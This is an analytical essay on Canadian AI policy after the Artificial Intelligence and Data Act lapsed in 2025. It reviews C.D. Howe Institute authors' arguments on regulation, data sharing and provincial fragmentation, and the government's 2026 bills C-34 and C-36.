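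Even for an important decision, a single explanation may not reveal discrimination. For example, a lender's software might mark down applicants from certain postal codes, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. An applicant might learn that her postal code counted against her, but not that the software rejected her group more often than others. The lender has the data to make that comparison. If the system was high-impact, AIDA would have required the lender to assess and reduce the risk of biased output before anyone complained.

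Some critics wanted the CPPA to do more against the exploitation of individuals and groups. Schwanen replied that privacy law could not fully solve such problems. His broadest claim was that Parliament should prohibit harmful conduct, such as hate speech, through laws that apply whatever technology people use. He thought that limiting technologies because they might incidentally cause harm would probably have damaging unintended consequences.

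Schwanen did not apply this claim to AIDA, and his footnote on the Act contains no criticism. But the claim, if correct, counts against AIDA, because the Act regulated a technology. An employer who ranked job applicants with biased software might have had several duties under it, while one who used a biased paper checklist would have had none. This objection is an inference from the 2023 paper, but Schwanen did oppose "ill-targeted pre-emptive rules" for AI in a later memo, *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation*.

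The claim is weak as an objection to AIDA's main duties. The Act required precautions rather than banning systems. Its precautions against biased output applied the general standard of human rights law where, as the government had argued, victims may never learn of the bias. Solove, whom Schwanen cited with approval, compared privacy standards to safety standards for food and cars. Governments have specific rules for those products as well as general laws against causing harm.

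Schwanen's warning is a stronger objection to the breadth of the minister's later amendments. A national chain of phone repair shops like the one in ITIF's example would have had to assess, test and document a system that could do little harm, and the expense would have brought its customers almost no benefit.

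## After the bill died: the Institute's authors from 2025 to 2026

Bill C-27 spent 2024 before the Commons industry committee, which never sent it back to the House. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament, and the bill lapsed. To revive AIDA, a government would have to reintroduce it and pass it through three readings in each chamber, as the law firm Blakes explained in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025). An election followed on 28 April, and the government has not reintroduced the Act. The government had never published the regulations meant to supply AIDA's details, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025).

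Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), two geographers at McGill University, argued in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that the government missed several opportunities while drafting AIDA, and that the resulting delays killed the Act. Like Scassa, they criticized the lack of consultation and the department's double role as promoter and regulator of AI. They added that the Act left out workers' rights. The department later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill, but only nine were with civil society.

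This better explains why AIDA was still in committee after two and a half years than why it died. The lawyer Wagner (2025) pointed out that prorogation also ended bills on cyber security and online harms. AIDA shared a bill with two privacy acts that had their own critics, so a better AI act might have been stuck in the same committee.

By 17 January 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), a paper from outside the Institute, had already discussed what should come next. The earliest known comment on the bill's death by a C.D. Howe Institute author dates from 14 November 2025.

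### Sen's argument from Sora

Anindya Sen, an economist at the University of Waterloo, wrote that comment as an Intelligence Memo for the C.D. Howe Institute. Ottawa had just finished a 30-day consultation for its AI Strategy Task Force. The topics included commercialization, infrastructure and safe AI systems, but Sen saw no discussion of safety standards or a new AI act. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had promised a privacy bill but had warned against an "over-index" on regulation.

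Sen thought that sensible legislation would lead to better innovation, and used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, as an example. Users had made realistic and offensive videos of dead celebrities and historical figures. OpenAI had released the app with a right to opt out instead of requiring permission first. It added safeguards after Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate and the American actors' union complained. Sen found it astounding that the company had not foreseen the damage to reputations and intellectual property. He argued that a consent rule would have limited that damage, and that a Canadian product with the same flaws would hurt public trust and Canadian sales abroad.

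From this he concluded that AIDA "was correct in seeking to address the AI harms" but had defined harm and "large-scale systems" poorly. AIDA's term was "high-impact systems", and scale was only one of seven factors the government had planned to weigh. Sen did not say what either definition should have been.

AIDA's definitions leave it unclear how far the act would have covered Sora. The act counted psychological harm and lost income, which a living person humiliated by a fake video might have shown, but a dead person could hardly have suffered either. None of the seven classes proposed in 2023 covered video generators as such. If Sora had qualified as a general-purpose system, OpenAI would have had to assess its risks and try to make its videos recognizable as artificial. But AIDA would not have required OpenAI to get permission from the people depicted, the rule Sen thought would have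 helped most.

A consent rule could also let a politician block a parody, and someone would have to decide who consents for the dead. The memo does not resolve either problem. Sen mentioned that OpenAI had defended satire as free speech, but did not say which satire the law should allow.

A famous estate and a large union had enough influence to get OpenAI to change course without a new law. The best support for his position is that an ordinary person who appears in a fake video has no such influence, and would benefit much more from a legal right to refuse.

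### Schwanen's argument for principles

A month later, Schwanen (2025) was more cautious about regulation in *Canada's AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution*. The *Financial Post* published the op-ed on 9 December, and the Institute issued a version of it as a memo eight days later. Schwanen did not mention AIDA or Sen in either.

He began with economic growth. Canada had invested heavily in AI research and talent, but he argued that skilled people and intellectual property eventually go where they can best be put to commercial use, so Ottawa had to give companies room to develop and sell products. He cited the White House's AI plan and the British prime minister's response to a review of the nuclear industry as signs that other governments accepted the need to remove unnecessary rules.

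Schwanen still wanted regulators to prevent "clearly spelled out harms" to privacy, reputation, competition and security. They might need new tools against deepfakes, or against AI systems that collude to fix prices or rig bids for public contracts. But he wanted regulators to follow the principles-based approach of Canadian banking regulation, which states the outcomes to achieve or avoid and leaves the means largely to firms and their supervisors. He argued that anyone writing more prescriptive rules presumes to know in advance who will cause which harms and how.

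The comparison with banking supports light regulation less than it seems to, because banks need a licence and answer to a permanent supervisor that can inspect their books, whereas anyone can release an AI system. Schwanen wanted regulators to track how people could use AI to cause harm, but he did not say which regulator would do this or what information companies would have to provide. The records and risk assessments required under AIDA would have supplied some of that information.

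It's also hard to place AIDA on his scale. The 2022 text was close to principles-based regulation, except that it left its scope undefined. The 2023 amendments were more prescriptive, but by spelling out more of what a company had to do, they removed some of the uncertainty that can discourage investment. Schwanen gave no estimate of how much investment either kind of rule would deter.

Sen and Schwanen agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both wanted government to state clearly which harms companies should avoid, and both worried about deepfakes. They differed mainly over how much to require before a product reaches the public. Sen wanted OpenAI to obtain permission before anyone could make a video of a real person. Schwanen's approach would more naturally allow the product and prohibit harmful uses. That would preserve many harmless videos, but enforcement may do little for the victim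 of a harmful one once thousands of people have copied it.

### Sen on the data that AI needs

The Institute's longest publication on AI policy after the bill died was *The Missing Pillar of Canada's AI Strategy* (Sen 2026), published on 12 February 2026. Sen turned from the harms of AI to the data companies need to build it, and mentioned AIDA only in a footnote on what Bill C-27 had contained.

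A proposed right to data portability lapsed with the bill. It would have let people obtain their data in a usable form and move it to another company. The European Union and Quebec have such a right, but Canada has no federal one. In earlier work, Sen suggested that people could use this right to sell the data they generate on platforms such as Google's and Meta's. The Commentary records two doubts about a market for personal data. Buyers might want data only on people with high incomes, and people who refuse to sell could still lose privacy when similar people sell.

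Sen's main proposal for privacy law was a social-benefit test, which would require an organization to weigh the benefits of sharing data against the drawbacks. He illustrated it with a model developed for health data. Let *d* be the amount of data that a hospital or other custodian releases. Society gains *B(d)* in new knowledge and products, the custodian spends *C(d)* on storing, protecting and supplying the data, and individuals face expected harm *H(d)* from breaches of privacy. The best amount maximizes *B(d) − C(d) − H(d)*. At that point, the benefit of releasing a little more data equals the custodian's extra cost plus the extra harm to individuals.

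Sen assumed that benefits level off as data accumulates, while harm rises faster and faster. In an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, a hospital is deciding how many batches of patient records to release. For simplicity, each batch costs the hospital the same, although Sen expected economies of scale.

| Batch | Benefit to society | Cost to hospital | Expected harm to patients | Net gain |
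|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | −7.5 |

The hospital should release two batches. If it ignored the harm to patients, it would release a third, because the benefit of 4 exceeds its own cost of 1.

The model does not fit Sen's complaint very well, because he thought Canadian custodians shared too little, while a custodian that ignores harm in the model shares too much. Custodians likely share too little for a reason he gave elsewhere in the paper, which is that they gain nothing directly from a release and may be liable if something goes wrong. This gives them an incentive to refuse even the first batch. A test would change that only if the law also limited the liability of a hospital that had applied it properly, and Sen did not say how the law should do so.

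Expected harm is also the hardest figure to estimate. Sen described how Australia's health department published billing records for about 2.9 million people with their identities removed. Researchers then identified professional athletes by matching their treatments to public reports of injuries. If officials had run the test beforehand, they might well have estimated little harm and approved the release.

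Sen proposed ways to reduce the risk. One was federated learning, in which Statistics Canada could train a company's model on confidential records and return only the model's numerical weights, so the company never saw the records. He wanted a pilot program to give companies easier access to such data, including a database that follows 20 percent of tax filers from 1982 onward. Private-sector researchers can apparently already apply for Statistics Canada's detailed data for a fee, but Sen found no strong evidence that they do. That suggests the approval process may be as much an obstacle as the law.

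### Provincial rules and existing law

*Canada's AI Coordination Gap* (Naglie 2026), published in January, a month before Sen's paper, looked at what the bill's death meant for companies that sell across the country. Harvey Naglie, a former policy adviser at Ontario's finance ministry, argued that the failure of Bill C-27 had "fueled active divergence" among the provinces. Quebec and Alberta had their own privacy rules, British Columbia was working on a new framework, and Ontario had passed a law that allowed for AI requirements in its public sector.

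The bill's death can explain only part of this, since Schwanen had already warned of a patchwork of privacy laws in 2023, when the bill was still before Parliament. Naglie's point is stronger for public-sector AI. Although AIDA would not have governed provincial purchasing, a federal definition of a high-impact system might have given the provinces a common starting point.

Naglie wanted governments to agree on common forms for risk assessments and incident reports, and to recognize one another's approvals, so that a supplier could prove compliance once. He did not ask for identical rules. The federal-provincial committee on internal trade could manage this, with federal money conditional on provinces' cooperation. He also wanted a modernized federal baseline for privacy and AI oversight, with minimum standards of governance and transparency for "high impact uses". This baseline was closer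 to AIDA's main idea than anything Schwanen proposed, although Naglie agreed with Schwanen that governments should avoid dictating technical design.

Schwanen and Rosalie Wyonch, the Institute's associate director of research, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Reshaping Canada's Economy. Policy Must Catch Up* (2026), an April memo that came from a podcast. They accepted that biased or unexplained decisions in credit, hiring and health care have real consequences, and that too little regulation can erode trust. But they thought governments should update existing consumer, competition, human rights and liability law where necessary "instead of creating entirely new, overlapping regimes". They wanted oversight to concentrate on plausible and material harms, and regulators to permit sandboxes. Sen had also proposed sandboxes, linked to universities and regional industries such as fisheries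 in Nova Scotia and farming in Manitoba.

Updating existing law to cover the Ontario company that sells software for ranking job applicants could mean amending human rights law to make companies test such tools for bias hidden from applicants and publish the results. This would recreate much of AIDA inside another law. Since most Canadian employers come under provincial human rights law, the provinces would have to do most of the updating. If each did so differently, the company would face the fragmentation that Naglie described. AIDA would have avoided some of this by using the federal trade power to regulate the seller.

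Schwanen and Wyonch also warned that investment could leave if Canadian rules were significantly more restrictive than those of trading partners. They offered no evidence of how many firms would move, and the partners they named, including the United States and the European Union, have different rules, so a Canadian rule could easily be stricter than the American one and looser than the European one. The warning is most useful as a reason for Canada to accept foreign compliance documents, which would save companies money whichever standard it chose.

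In August 2026 an Institute working group discussed AI scribes, which draft doctors' clinical notes. The Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI's Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada's Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 providers registered for a national program within two weeks, and that about 90 percent of clinicians in an evaluation found the tools valuable. The group feared that fragmented purchasing and regulation would stop Canada from building a competitive industry on this demand. But Ontario's purchasing agency had assessed 20 products and found some incorrect medical information in every one. Common rules would help the companies that sell scribes, but on this evidence those rules should include serious testing. AIDA would probably have required such testing under its proposed health care class.

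### What Ottawa did in 2026

The government chose a strategy and narrower bills instead of a new AI act. It announced the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, and later that month tabled two bills that supplied some of its specifics, according to Young (2026), in *Major changes coming to federal privacy oversight*. No Institute author is known to have commented on either bill. The closest to a comment is Naglie's 10 June memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, mostly about how to spend the strategy's money well. He approved of plans to modernize privacy and online safety law and expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, because standards and trust help a market function.

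Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on the day of Naglie's memo (Parliament of Canada, *C-34*, 2026). It would cover social media, chatbots and other online services, and would be among the first Canadian laws to put safety duties directly on chatbot operators, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). By 5 December, the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

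The bill would deal with only part of the problem Sen saw in Sora. It would require labels on synthetic content, but a label does not give the person in a video any control over it. Social media companies would have to remove some material within 24 hours, but Osler mentions only child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and a fake speech by Martin Luther King Jr. would be neither.

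Bill C-34 also repeats AIDA's reliance on later rules. Geist (2026) writes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the government has left dozens of important issues to regulations, and that one MP claimed settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages. This is riskier than it was in AIDA because AIDA's main duties would have waited for the regulations, while Bill C-34 would first require large platforms to bar users under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms could get an exemption only after a new Digital Safety Commission approved their safety plans. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, the commission might need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. MediaPolicy.ca reported that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to delay the ban until the commission could review the safety plans.

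A ban before any review of a platform's safeguards looks like the kind of pre-emptive rule Schwanen opposed. He might still accept the bill's broader duty to protect children, under which platforms would propose their own methods.

The government tabled the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June and called it a cornerstone of the strategy (Government of Canada, 2026). It replaces only the privacy part of Bill C-27 and contains no new version of AIDA (DLA Piper, 2026), although it has provisions on automated decisions. Its maximum penalties match those of the CPPA (Gowling WLG, 2026). The bill was still awaiting second-reading debate in the summer (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026), and no later progress has come to light.

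Bill C-36 provides for a separate Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, whereas AIDA had only a commissioner inside the minister's department. It also drops the tribunal proposed in Bill C-27, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026). Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether one powerful body should oversee both online safety and privacy.

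Ottawa has moved closer to Schwanen and Wyonch's position than to Sen's 2025 memo by relying on a revised privacy law without a general AI act. Outside the Institute, Stevenson and da Mota argued in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that the government should coordinate existing rules before writing new ones, a position similar to Naglie's.

Sen's social-benefit test would be hard to reconcile with Bill C-36, because the bill recognizes privacy as a fundamental right. A test that adds up gains and losses can allow serious harm to a few patients if enough other people benefit, and a fundamental right is supposed to make that harder. The bill's revived exception for legitimate interests doesn't resolve this tension, because the version in Bill C-27 did not count the benefit to society as a whole, which Sen wanted to include.

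The government also held a consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 22 September. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) doubted that Bill C-36 would make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. He proposed a separate act requiring companies to disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data and official demands for users' information. Such a law would come closer than either bill to the AI act whose absence Sen regretted in 2025, but it would not have prevented the trouble with Sora, because OpenAI could have published its opt-out policy in full and still released the app.
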